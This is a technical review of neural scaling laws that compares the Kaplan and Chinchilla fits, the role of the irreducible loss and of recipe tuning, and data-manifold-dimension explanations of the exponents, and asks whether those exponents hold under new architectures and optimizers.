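# Data-Driven Explanations of Neural Scaling Exponents, and Whether Forecasts Built on Them Survive New Architectures and Optimizers

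## Scaling exponents, how they are measured, and what a change of recipe could alter

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's loss to the resources used to train it. Most of the research concerns language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A language model's loss is its average penalty per token for poor predictions, measured in nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The resources are the number of adjustable parameters in the network, the number of tokens in the training data, and the amount of arithmetic that training takes, which is called compute and counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). When any of these grows, the loss falls roughly as a power of it. For planning, laboratories train small models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results, and extend it to estimate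 how well a far more expensive model will perform.

The size of that power is the scaling exponent. Several theories attribute it to the training data, and if they are right, it should stay the same when the network's architecture or training method changes. A rival view attributes it to generic features of the networks. The answer matters for forecasting because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and may choose architectures and training methods that nobody has studied.

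### The formula and its parts

Most researchers now write the law in the form that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed after training more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula is often called Chinchilla, after a 70-billion-parameter model that the same team trained to test its conclusions.

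E is the irreducible loss, which remains even at infinite scale. Even an ideal predictor would incur it, because text is not fully predictable, and it should equal the entropy of the text. The rest of the loss is reducible. The term A/N^α is the loss added by having only N parameters, even if the network is perfectly trained. The term B/D^β is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample. The powers α and β are the scaling exponents, and A and B are coefficients. Each reducible term forms a straight line when plotted against its resource on logarithmic axes, with the exponent setting the slope and the coefficient setting the height. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

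The prediction task determines the irreducible loss, which is zero for some tasks. In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026), the networks learn from deterministic physical calculations, which leave no residual uncertainty. The researchers therefore expected an irreducible loss of zero, and their fit gave that value.

A third exponent, for compute, follows from the other two. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, more parameters mean fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss over N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At the optimum, the two reducible terms therefore have a constant ratio, whatever the budget. The optimal N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β). If α and β are equal, γ is half of either. Hoffmann's values give a γ of about 0.15.

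### What counts as the recipe

The recipe is everything chosen in training a model except the data. It includes the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the parameters), hyperparameters such as the batch size, and the schedule for raising and lowering the learning rate. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) add the method of initializing the parameters, and describe the course of learning and the final model as critically sensitive to all these choices.

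The notation L(N, D) leaves out the recipe. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) points out that there are many models of size N and many ways to train each of them on D tokens. Ideally L(N, D) would be the loss under the best of these. In practice a study tries one configuration per size, and its fitted constants are specific to those configurations. By definition no recipe can reduce the loss below E, but a change of recipe can alter A, B, α and β. The practical question is which of these it alters.

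### Coefficient changes and exponent changes

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported a compute exponent of 0.05. Suppose reducible loss falls as A/C^γ, where C is compute and γ has that value. A recipe that doubles efficiency then behaves like the old one with 2C in place of C. The exponent stays at 0.05, and the coefficient A is divided by 2^0.05, or about 1.035. The new recipe reaches any given loss with half the compute, whatever the model's size.

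Suppose instead that a recipe raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06, and that both recipes perform equally at some starting budget. Scaling up the old recipe by a factor of s cuts its reducible loss by a factor of s^0.05. The new recipe achieves the same reduction with a scale-up of only s^(0.05/0.06) = s^(5/6), which saves a factor of s^(1/6). This factor is about 3.2 when the old recipe scales up a thousandfold, 10 at a millionfold, and about 32 at a billionfold. A forecaster who assumed a permanent twofold saving would underestimate it by a factor of 5 at a millionfold scale-up.

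The two cases are hard to distinguish in small experiments. Across a hundredfold range of compute, the higher exponent reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.2 at the top of the range, where the reducible losses under the two recipes differ by less than 5 percent. A team that compares the recipes only at that size will report that efficiency doubled, but cannot tell whether the gain will stay the same or grow with more compute.

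Some changes of recipe produce gains that grow with scale, and one of them does so without changing α or β. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most additional compute for larger models, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow at about the same rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes the Chinchilla formula and calculates how much compute is saved by switching from the first rule to the second. At budgets of around 10^23 FLOPs and above, the saving is approximately a power of compute. This is because, if D grows only as C^0.27, the data term falls as C^(−0.27β). With β = 0.28, that is an exponent of about 0.08, half of the 0.15 available under the best split. Any claim that "the exponent" survived a new recipe should therefore specify whether it means the exponent for compute, parameters or data, since the first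 can change while the other two stay the same.

### Three sets of fitted values

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models since, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding parameters that turn tokens into vectors. They also trained LSTMs, an older recurrent design, for comparison. They described the loss as a pure power of each resource, without subtracting an irreducible loss, and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters thus multiplied the loss by 0.95. They acknowledged that the loss had to flatten eventually at some level above zero, since natural language has some entropy, but they saw no sign that their models were approaching that level and did not know what it was. They also warned that the constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning,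 because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is cut into tokens. A change of tokenization should rescale the whole loss without changing the exponents.

Two years later, Hoffmann's exponent for parameters was 0.34, more than four times Kaplan's, and the exponent for data was 0.28, about three times Kaplan's.

Hoffmann's numbers later needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the formula. After excluding five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, they obtained α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82, with standard errors of about 0.02 on each exponent. The original fitting program had stopped before it converged because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimised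 small enough to trigger the stopping rule. Rounding added further error, since writing the data exponent as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 10^11 tokens.

The data exponent rose from 0.28 in one fit to the Chinchilla runs to 0.37 in another, although the network and the text were the same in both. That is an increase of about 32%, compared with 20% for the step from 0.05 to 0.06 in the arithmetic above.

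### What the irreducible loss does to a fit

Most of the gap between Kaplan's exponents and Hoffmann's comes from whether the fitted formula includes a floor, meaning a constant loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. In Hoffmann's formula, with his rounded constants, the data term vanishes when data is unlimited. The loss of a model with N parameters is then 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34, where 1.69 is the floor.

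| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Slope of total loss since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^7 | 1.69 | 3.38 | |
| 10^8 | 0.77 | 2.46 | 0.14 |
| 10^9 | 0.35 | 2.04 | 0.08 |
| 10^10 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.04 |
| 10^11 | 0.07 | 1.76 | 0.02 |

The reducible loss follows a power law with exponent 0.34, so it falls by the same factor at every step, but the total loss does not because it includes a constant term, E = 1.69. A straight line drawn on logarithmic axes through total losses of 2.46 at 10^8 parameters and 1.85 at 10^10 would give an exponent of about 0.06. In general, the slope of the total loss at any point on these axes is α multiplied by the reducible share of the loss, (L − E)/L. This slope shrinks as models grow, so a fit that omits E gives an average over whichever sizes the study covered.

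Real models show the same effect. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted six models of the Pythia family, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without an irreducible loss E. Leaving E out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. They conclude that the usual straight line on a log-log plot should be a curve. Subtracting E first would straighten it, but that requires a very accurate value of E, which often can only come from the fit itself.

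Omitting the floor E from the fit can make a better recipe appear to scale worse. For example, a recipe that halved A in Hoffmann's formula and left α and E unchanged would give a gain equivalent to almost eight times the parameters. The losses at 10^8 and 10^10 parameters would become 2.08 and 1.77, and a line through them on log-log axes would have a slope of 0.035, compared with 0.062 for the old recipe. The exponent would appear to fall even though only the coefficient had changed. Reports that an exponent did or did not move under a new recipe are therefore hard to interpret unless they state how the fit treated the floor.

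### Counting and tuning

The floor explains only part of the disagreement. According to the table above, models as small as most of Kaplan's should have given a slope well over 0.076 and a visible bend, but Kaplan reported an almost perfectly straight line. Two papers from 2024 trace the rest of the disagreement, mainly through the allocation exponent, which is the power of compute with which the optimal model size grows.

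*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the gap between the two sets of exponents to Kaplan's leaving embedding parameters out of the model size. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model, but they make up half of the total when the other parameters number about ten million. Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from the count in the Chinchilla formula, simulated twenty models across Kaplan's range of sizes, and fitted a power law to the results. They got an allocation exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, whereas the same formula gives about 0.5 when embeddings are counted. The relationship in that range is not strictly a power law, so the fit is a local approximation to a curve. With the same changes, and with the irreducible loss left out, they also roughly recovered Kaplan's compute exponent, which they take as 0.057, from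 a formula in which the true exponent is 0.178.

Porian and colleagues ran more than 900 training runs and changed one thing at a time. On the web-text dataset RefinedWeb, their reproduction of Kaplan's set-up gave an allocation exponent of 0.84. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which Kaplan had omitted, lowered it to 0.71. Kaplan's fixed warmup, the opening period in which the learning rate climbs, was so long that the smallest models reached their optimal stopping point before it ended. Shortening it for small models lowered the exponent to 0.60. Adding a learning rate decay matched to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected was the main cause, lowered it only to 0.57. Replacing the decay with a constant learning rate, and tuning that rate, the batch size and one optimizer setting for each model size, brought the exponent to 0.50.

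The first correction is bookkeeping, but warmup and tuning are part of the recipe, and changing them moved a measured exponent from 0.71 to 0.50 with data and architecture fixed. This may not undermine data-driven explanations of the exponent, because the effects of a poor recipe could fade with scale. Any fixed warmup eventually becomes short relative to the run, and Porian and colleagues found that large models are less sensitive to their hyperparameters. On this reading, the badly tuned small runs depart from the scaling law and distort the fitted slope, while the slope at large scale stays the same. The losses are consistent with this. Shortening the warmup and tuning the hyperparameters each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets and by very little at the largest, so the loss appears to fall faster with compute under a careless recipe than under a careful one. Learning-rate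 decay is harder to explain this way, because its benefit grew with compute and it appeared to make the loss decline faster.

Tuning also affected whether the fitted law could be extrapolated. A power law with a floor fitted the losses of the tuned runs and extrapolated well, and a 901-million-parameter model trained later on a larger budget matched the predicted curve. The same kind of fit extrapolated poorly for the untuned runs. Porian and colleagues suggest that a predictable trend is a sign of well-chosen hyperparameters. A recipe that nobody has yet learned to tune may therefore not show a clean exponent.

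### How firmly a ladder of models fixes the exponent

Even when the formula includes an irreducible loss, E, and the models are trained carefully, the exponent is only loosely determined, because raising E and the exponent together barely changes the curve over the sizes anyone has measured. For example, when Besiroglu and colleagues put back the five outlying Chinchilla runs, out of 245 in total, the data exponent rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and E rose from 1.82 to 1.89.

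Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much this looseness matters for forecasts. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published ladders in the standard way, then searched for other sets of constants that matched the same data at least as well. They extended the highest and lowest of these curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. For the same target loss, the two curves implied amounts of compute that differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder and up to 146 on the others. Part of the spread came from fitting programs that stopped short of the best solution, but better programs would not remove it. On synthetic data, two fits whose errors were provably within 1 percent of the minimum still disagreed by a factor of about 75. Raising the compute exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the required compute by a factor of only 2.6 over the same distance. The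 curves differ less in loss, because near the floor they are so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, but the compute ratios are what matter for forecasting when a given level of performance will arrive.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla form describes Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicts held-out larger runs increasingly badly as the compute gap widens. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) combine Kaplan's form with Chinchilla's by raising the sum of the two reducible terms to a further power. When fitted to a full grid of runs from the Farseer family of models, the combined form did about as well as Chinchilla's at the farthest extrapolation. When fitted to only an L-shaped portion of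 the grid, it cut the error there to about a sixth of Chinchilla's. The extra power also changes the meaning of α. With unlimited data, the exponent for model size is now α times the extra power, so α values from papers that use different forms may not be comparable.

A scaling law can give sound advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens even when its exponents are uncertain and its forecast of the resulting loss is poor. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a fresh recovery of Hoffmann's data points from the published figure. The confidence interval on the allocation exponent was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width that Hoffmann and colleagues had stated, but the central value was still 0.50. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi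 and colleagues, 2025) explains this stability by showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). The ratio therefore hardly changes as long as α and β are nearly equal, whatever their common value. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) imposed equality when fitting runs on C4, another web-text dataset, and obtained a shared exponent of 0.353.

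### Two targets for a theory

The table below lists the values. The compute exponents follow from the other two exponents by the formula for γ, except in Kaplan's and Porian's rows.

| Fit | Irreducible loss | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none subtracted | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 |
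| The same, with five outlying runs | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.20 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues (exponents tied) | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.18 |
| Porian and colleagues (tuned runs) | fitted | | | about 0.1 |

A theory of scaling exponents has to target either the slope of the total loss, which is between 0.05 and 0.1, or the exponent of the reducible loss, which is around a third for parameters and between 0.28 and 0.45 for data. Matching one is no evidence of matching the other. The reducible loss is the better target for natural text, because the total loss has a floor above zero and so cannot follow a power law indefinitely. A total-loss exponent such as 0.076 therefore describes only a particular range of model sizes, and a theory that reproduces it should also explain why it holds over that range and no other. The reducible exponents are the right quantity to explain, but estimates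 of them are only as accurate as the estimate of the floor, E.

### Three grades of recipe-independence

The claim that data set the exponent "independently of the recipe" can mean three things, and each supports a different kind of forecast.

In the strongest version, the exponent stays the same and a new recipe changes only the coefficients. A forecaster can then keep the old exponent and estimate the new coefficients from a few small runs, and a saving measured at small scale persists unchanged at large scale. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), which fits the Chinchilla runs with exponents held at one third, describes this situation with the physics term "universality class". The term means a set of systems that share their exponents but differ in their details and coefficients. Exponents can be independent of the recipe whether they come from the data or from something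 the networks have in common.

In a weaker version, the loss still follows a power law with a floor, but the exponent changes. Hoffmann and colleagues evidently thought this possible, since they wrote that future models and training approaches should try to raise the fitted powers. The old exponent would then be useless for forecasting with a new recipe, but the method would still work, because somebody could tune the recipe, train a new ladder of models and extrapolate again. Until they do, an efficiency gain measured at one size is weak evidence of the gain at another.

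The weakest version of the data-driven explanation is that the data only limit how large the exponent can be. Hoffmann and colleagues cite a similar limit, though theirs comes from optimization theory. They expect the data term to fall no faster than 1/D^(1/2) for training methods that follow noisy gradients. Their fitted exponent of 0.28 is far below the 0.5 that this limit allows. If a new recipe reached the limit while α, the exponent for model size, stayed at 0.34, the compute exponent would rise from 0.15 to 0.20. From a common starting point, the new recipe would reduce the compute needed to match the old one by a factor of about 5 after a thousandfold scale-up and about 28 after a millionfold one. A forecaster who knew only the limit could rule out larger reductions from improving the data exponent, but could not say how much of the 28-fold reduction a particular recipe would achieve.

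## The dimension of the data as an explanation

One way to explain a scaling exponent from the data is to count the directions in which the data vary. A photograph of a cup on a turntable has thousands of pixels, but if only the turntable moves, a single number, the angle, determines every pixel. Such photographs lie along a curve in the space of possible images. Real datasets vary in more than one direction, but usually in far fewer directions than there are raw inputs. The number of directions is the intrinsic dimension, d, and the surface on which the data lie is the data manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) argues that d sets the exponent for model size, because a surface with more dimensions takes more parameters to cover.

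### From cells to an exponent

Sharma and Kaplan start from ordinary curve fitting. A model approximates a smooth function on a d-dimensional unit cube by dividing the cube into small cells of side s and fitting each cell separately.

1. The number of cells is N = s^(−d), so s = N^(−1/d). Halving the side of the cells takes 2^d times as many of them.
2. If every cell uses the same number of parameters, N also measures the size of the model, up to a constant factor.
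3. A model that fits one constant value per cell makes an error proportional to s. A model that fits a linear function per cell also captures the slope, so its remaining error comes from the curvature and is proportional to s^2.
4. The squared error of the linear fit is therefore proportional to s^4, which equals N^(−4/d).

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. Such networks compute piecewise-linear functions, so the derivation suggests α ≈ 4/d. If d is 4, α is 1, and doubling the parameters halves the loss. If d is 40, α is 0.1, and halving the loss takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

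Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that the step from cubes to neural networks is a conjecture. They assume that a trained network first maps its inputs onto the data manifold and then uses its capacity to divide up that manifold. A ReLU network can have many more linear pieces than parameters, but they argue that it cannot adjust those pieces independently, so the number of parameters limits how finely it can divide the manifold.

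The theory applies to a language model's reducible loss, which is the amount by which its loss exceeds the entropy of the text. To leading order, this excess is a squared error in the predicted probabilities, so it scales with the same exponent.

The argument also explains why power laws hold over such a long range. If d is 12, doubling the resolution of the cells takes 4,096 times as many parameters, so a trend that holds over even a modest change in resolution will span several orders of magnitude in model size.

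### What the 4 depends on

Sharma and Kaplan also give a general formula, α = (k+1)p/d, for a model that fits a polynomial of degree k in each cell and a loss equal to the error raised to the power p. Linear pieces (k = 1) and squared error (p = 2) give α = 4/d. To test the dependence on p, Sharma and Kaplan trained networks with several loss functions on a task with d of about 7, and the exponents followed 2p/d.

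The degree k is a property of the learner. On the same data, a learner that fitted quadratic pieces to a sufficiently smooth function would have an exponent of 6/d instead of 4/d. The exponent therefore depends on the learner as well as the data, even if d depends only on the data.

A typical smooth function should give an exponent near 4/d, but a network may learn an unusually simple function much faster, so Sharma and Kaplan claim in general only that α is at least about 4/d. This is a lower bound on the exponent, whereas in the weakest version of recipe-independence the data set an upper bound. A forecaster who trusts the lower bound can expect a competent learner to improve at least that fast, but cannot rule out a new recipe that improves much faster.

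### Two regimes

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to dataset size. If D training examples are spread over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). A network that fits the examples and interpolates smoothly between them makes errors that depend on this distance, and accurate piecewise-linear interpolation again gives an exponent of 4/d. Bahri and colleagues call this the resolution-limited regime. It occurs when either the data or the parameters are effectively unlimited and the other limits how finely the network can resolve the manifold. The exponents for data and parameters should then be equal, which they also derive for linear models from the spectrum of a kernel.

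In the variance-limited regime, the exponent is 1 whatever the data, so it doesn't depend on d. As a network of fixed size, say a thousand parameters, trains on more examples, its loss approaches the lowest value it can reach, and the gap shrinks as 1/D. This is because an average over D random examples differs from the true average with a variance proportional to 1/D. If training responds smoothly to such differences, the expected loss gap shrinks at the same rate. A similar argument applies to very wide networks trained on a small dataset, where the gap to the infinitely wide network shrinks as 1/width.

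Bahri and colleagues tested this on networks with about a thousand parameters, and on networks up to 11,585 units wide trained on about 100 examples. They found exponents close to 1 across several image datasets, two loss functions, and fully connected and convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter across an image). This exponent is fully independent of the recipe, but it describes only how one model approaches its own limit. Bahri and colleagues consider the resolution-limited regime closer to how people train networks in practice, and the Chinchilla exponents of around a third are far below 1.

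### Measuring the dimension

To test the theory on real data, researchers need to measure d independently of the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan estimated it from the activations of a trained network, the numbers its units produce for a given input. They mostly used the last hidden layer.

Their main tool was the two-nearest-neighbour method. For each data point, it computes the ratio μ = r2/r1, where r1 is the distance to the nearest other point and r2 is the distance to the second nearest. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^d, so the share of points whose ratio exceeds m is m^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points on a curve, but for only one in eight in three dimensions. Plotting the negative logarithm of the share against the logarithm of m gives a line with slope d. The density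 of the data cancels out if it is roughly constant over such short distances.

The method loses accuracy as d grows and the two distances become almost equal. Their median ratio is 1.26 in three dimensions but only 1.008 in ninety. On synthetic data of known dimension, Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to a d of about 20. Above that, it usually underestimated d.

### Tests on problems with a known number of variables

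The theory is most accurate on artificial problems. Sharma and Kaplan trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate a "teacher", a network with fixed random weights. They varied the number of inputs that affected the teacher's output from 2 to 19 and generated fresh examples throughout, so the data never ran out. With both squared error and cross-entropy (the loss that language models use), 4/α closely matched the measured d. The measured d rose by only about 10 percent from the smallest student to the largest.

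The number of inputs matched less closely, growing as about 5.5/α instead of 4/α. Selecting the teachers with the most nonlinear outputs brought this down to 4.6/α. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that random teachers do not make full use of their inputs. Bahri and colleagues varied the dataset size, with 2 to 9 inputs, and found exponents close to 4/d, where d is the number of inputs.

Another experiment shows how the exponent can exceed 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan trained students on a three-input teacher (4/α = 3.3) and on a six-input teacher (4/α = 4.9), then used the sum of the two teachers' outputs as the target. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the two separate dimensions, but 4/α stayed close to the larger of the two, because a network can learn the two parts separately and add the results. The exponent therefore depends on the dimension, the structure of the target function, and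 whether the learner can exploit that structure.

Particle physics provides a more realistic test in which d is known in advance. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (Bahl, Bresó-Pla et al., 2026) trained networks to predict the squared amplitude of a particle collision, which determines how probable the collision is, from the momenta of the particles. The answers come from exact calculations and have almost no noise. If a collision produces n particles, d = 3n − 4. With three particles, d is 5 and 4/d is 0.8, but the measured data exponent was between 1.7 and 1.9.

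Across eleven types of collision, the exponents fell as the number of particles rose, and they stayed above 4/d except in collisions that produce only two particles. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in the functions for those collisions violate the assumption of smoothness. They also compared a plain network with a transformer designed to respect the symmetries of the problem. On a collision that produces five particles, the two had similar data exponents, but the transformer had a smaller coefficient. On the three-particle collision, the transformer was hard to tune and followed a power law less closely.

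The same work measures the error in a forecast that relies on the dimension alone. For a collision with four outgoing particles, 4/d is 0.5, but the measured data exponent was 0.94. Bahl and colleagues estimated how many examples would bring the loss down to 0.001. Extrapolating with the exponent of 0.5 gave 560,000 examples, about 30 times the 17,000 actually needed. Two small training runs, which together took less than four minutes of computing time, gave an exponent of 0.94 and the correct number of examples.

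### Tests on images

Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found that 4/α agreed well with the measured d. Even the smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones, which weakens the test because the theory assumes unlimited data. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets. Bahri and colleagues varied the amount of data for a four-layer convolutional network and for Wide ResNets, a larger and more modern design, and described the relationship between 4/α and d as "less clear" than in the teacher-student experiments.

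Bahri and colleagues merged the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, which changed the loss but had no visible effect on the data exponent. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect on the exponent. Both results fit an explanation based on the input data, since noise makes the images vary in additional directions while merging classes leaves the images unchanged. The result for merged classes is harder to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's definition of the manifold, which includes only features that matter for the task. Bahri and colleagues suggest that the networks may mostly learn the structure of the images, regardless of how people label them.

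The shape of the network also had some effect. For Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, the data exponent rose with width up to a point and then stopped changing, while increasing the depth from 10 to 40 layers made little difference. This is consistent with the data setting the exponent if the network is wide enough.

### Tests on language models

For language models, Sharma and Kaplan used Kaplan's parameter exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. They then measured d in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using the activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts, and concluded that it was at least 90. This satisfies the inequality but is far from equality, since 4/90 is 0.044, well below 0.076. When they used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead, d was about 7. They took this as a strong sign that the manifold looks different at different scales and may not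 have a single dimension.

Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 also describes the total loss. The theory is about the reducible loss, and Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for that loss implies a much lower dimension. The implied dimension also depends on the constant, which other theories set at 2 instead of 4. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), for instance, converts published exponents into dimensions with the formula 2/α. It treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates and considers Hoffmann's exponent easier to interpret than Kaplan's, which it attributes partly to under-training.

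| Parameter exponent | Dimension if α = 4/d | Dimension if α = 2/d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.076 (Kaplan and colleagues) | 53 | 26 |
| 0.34 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 12 | 6 |

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) prove error bounds for transformers. They consider functions whose values at two points differ by at most a constant times the distance between the points raised to a power β, where β is at most 1. For such functions on a d-dimensional manifold, they construct transformers with N parameters whose squared error falls at least as fast as N^(−2β/d). They also show that the best fit to D examples has an error that falls at least as fast as D^(−2β/(2β+d)), although they do not show that training would find that fit. Setting β = 1, they predict exponents of 2/d for parameters and 2/(2+d) for data.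 The numerator is 2 because functions this rough can have kinks everywhere, so fitting a slope in each small region is not guaranteed to be more accurate than fitting a constant.

Havrilla and Liao tested the predicted data exponent by training models with 125 million parameters on web pages, on database code and on simple synthetic stories. The measured exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. The stories had the lowest measured dimension and the highest exponent, as the theory predicts.

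The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a tolerance of 0.02 around an exponent of 0.12 allows any dimension from about 12 to 18. Havrilla and Liao also fitted straight lines to the total loss, whereas their theorem concerns an error that falls to zero. Subtracting a floor from the loss would raise the measured exponents, and the predictions could then be too low. The match was poorer for model size. Their estimated dimension of 15.6 for web text implies a parameter exponent of about 0.13, compared with Kaplan's 0.076. They suggest under-training of the largest models and the entropy of text as possible reasons.

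Their two formulas also imply that the data exponent should equal α/(1+α), where α is the parameter exponent. This relation can be tested without measuring d. Hoffmann's α of 0.34 gives 0.25, close to his data exponent of 0.28. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has an α of 0.348, which gives 0.26, but its data exponent is 0.366, closer to the equal exponents that Bahri and colleagues predict. Sharma and Kaplan had already noticed that data exponents in published experiments were almost always slightly larger than parameter exponents, whereas this relation requires them to be smaller. These results don't contradict the theorems, which only guarantee a minimum rate.

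Some combinations of these numbers do agree. Havrilla and Liao's estimates of d for text range from about 13 to 20, not far from the 12 implied by 4/d and Hoffmann's exponent. But one such match is not surprising with two constants, two exponents and several estimates of d to choose from, and neither paper was designed to test it. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, who propose a different theory in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), write that no earlier theory could quantitatively predict the exponents of any modern language model.

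### Whether the dimension belongs to the data

The theory supports recipe-independence only if d is a property of the data. But for text, researchers measure d inside a trained network, and the result depends on the method. Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 for GPT-2, while Havrilla and Liao found about 16 for a similar model trained on an open imitation of GPT-2's data. Havrilla and Liao used a different estimator, based on the distances to 20 neighbours. Sharma and Kaplan had tried a related version and judged that its values were probably too low. The predicted exponent is inversely proportional to d, so the two measurements give predictions that differ by a factor of more than five.

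The estimated dimension, d, also depends on the network and the length of the passages. On one text collection, Havrilla and Liao's estimate rose from 15.6 with a model of 410 million parameters to 20.0 with one of 12.8 billion. Doubling the length of the vectors that represent tokens raised the estimate for web text from 15.6 to 18.7. Longer passages lowered it, from 15.9 for very short ones to 12.9 at around 1,024 tokens. Havrilla and Liao describe the estimate as fairly stable, which is reasonable for explaining why exponents are small. It is not stable enough for a forecast, because a rise in d from 15.6 to 20.0 lowers the predicted parameter exponent by about a fifth, from 0.13 to 0.10.

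Sharma and Kaplan write that the manifold may depend on the model's architecture and activation functions. They predict that the best architectures will tend to have the smallest d, and therefore the largest exponents. Results on CIFAR-10 hint at this. Other researchers, using more powerful networks than Sharma and Kaplan's, had reported a larger exponent of about 0.5 and a smaller dimension of about 8. These values fit α = 4/d, but the exponent is for the error rate instead of the loss, and Sharma and Kaplan caution that the comparison is not clean. If the pattern is real, the formula is right, but a better recipe changes both α and d.

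Sharma and Kaplan nevertheless expect such changes to be small. Kaplan and colleagues had found similar exponents for LSTMs and transformers, and Sharma and Kaplan interpret this as a sign that better architectures do not greatly alter the manifold. They did not measure d and α together across architectures, which would have tested this directly.

The particle-physics experiments give the best evidence that d can be a property of the data. The two-nearest-neighbour method, applied to the last hidden layer, recovered the true dimension once a network had about 10,000 parameters and 10,000 training examples, with a slight overestimate on some larger datasets. The experiments used noise-free functions of at most 11 variables, which is within the range where the method is reliable. Text is neither noise-free nor limited to so few variables, and an estimator can return a plausible number even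 where no dimension exists. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) demonstrates this for modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Intrinsic dimension is undefined for the symmetry structure of the exact solution, but the standard estimators give a plausible value once the data are slightly perturbed.

A forecaster applying the theory to an unfamiliar recipe would have to measure d on networks trained with that recipe. If those networks came in several sizes, their losses would give the exponent directly.

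### Limits that apply to every learner

Statisticians have derived limits on error that apply to any learner. In 1982 Charles Stone studied how well a function of d variables can be estimated from n noisy observations. If the function is s-smooth, which roughly means that it has s well-behaved derivatives, the best achievable squared error falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)). This is called a minimax rate, meaning that for any method there is some s-smooth function on which the error falls no faster. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), suitably designed neural networks achieve Stone's rate but cannot beat it without further assumptions about the function.

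Stone's setting suits language because each next token is a random draw from the distribution the model has to learn. With s = 1, his rate matches Havrilla and Liao's rate for data. Without noise, the nearest-neighbour argument gives a faster rate of 2s/d for s of 1 or 2, and the 4/d of Bahri and colleagues is the case s = 2.

The limit depends on the smoothness s as well as the dimension d. If d is 15, the exponent is 0.12 for s = 1, 0.21 for s = 2 and 0.35 for s = 4. The data exponents from the Chinchilla runs, between 0.28 and 0.37 excluding outlying runs, would require an s of roughly 3 to 4. Havrilla and Liao assumed s = 1 for text and expect better estimates of its smoothness to improve their predictions. Until somebody measures s independently, researchers can adjust it to match almost any exponent.

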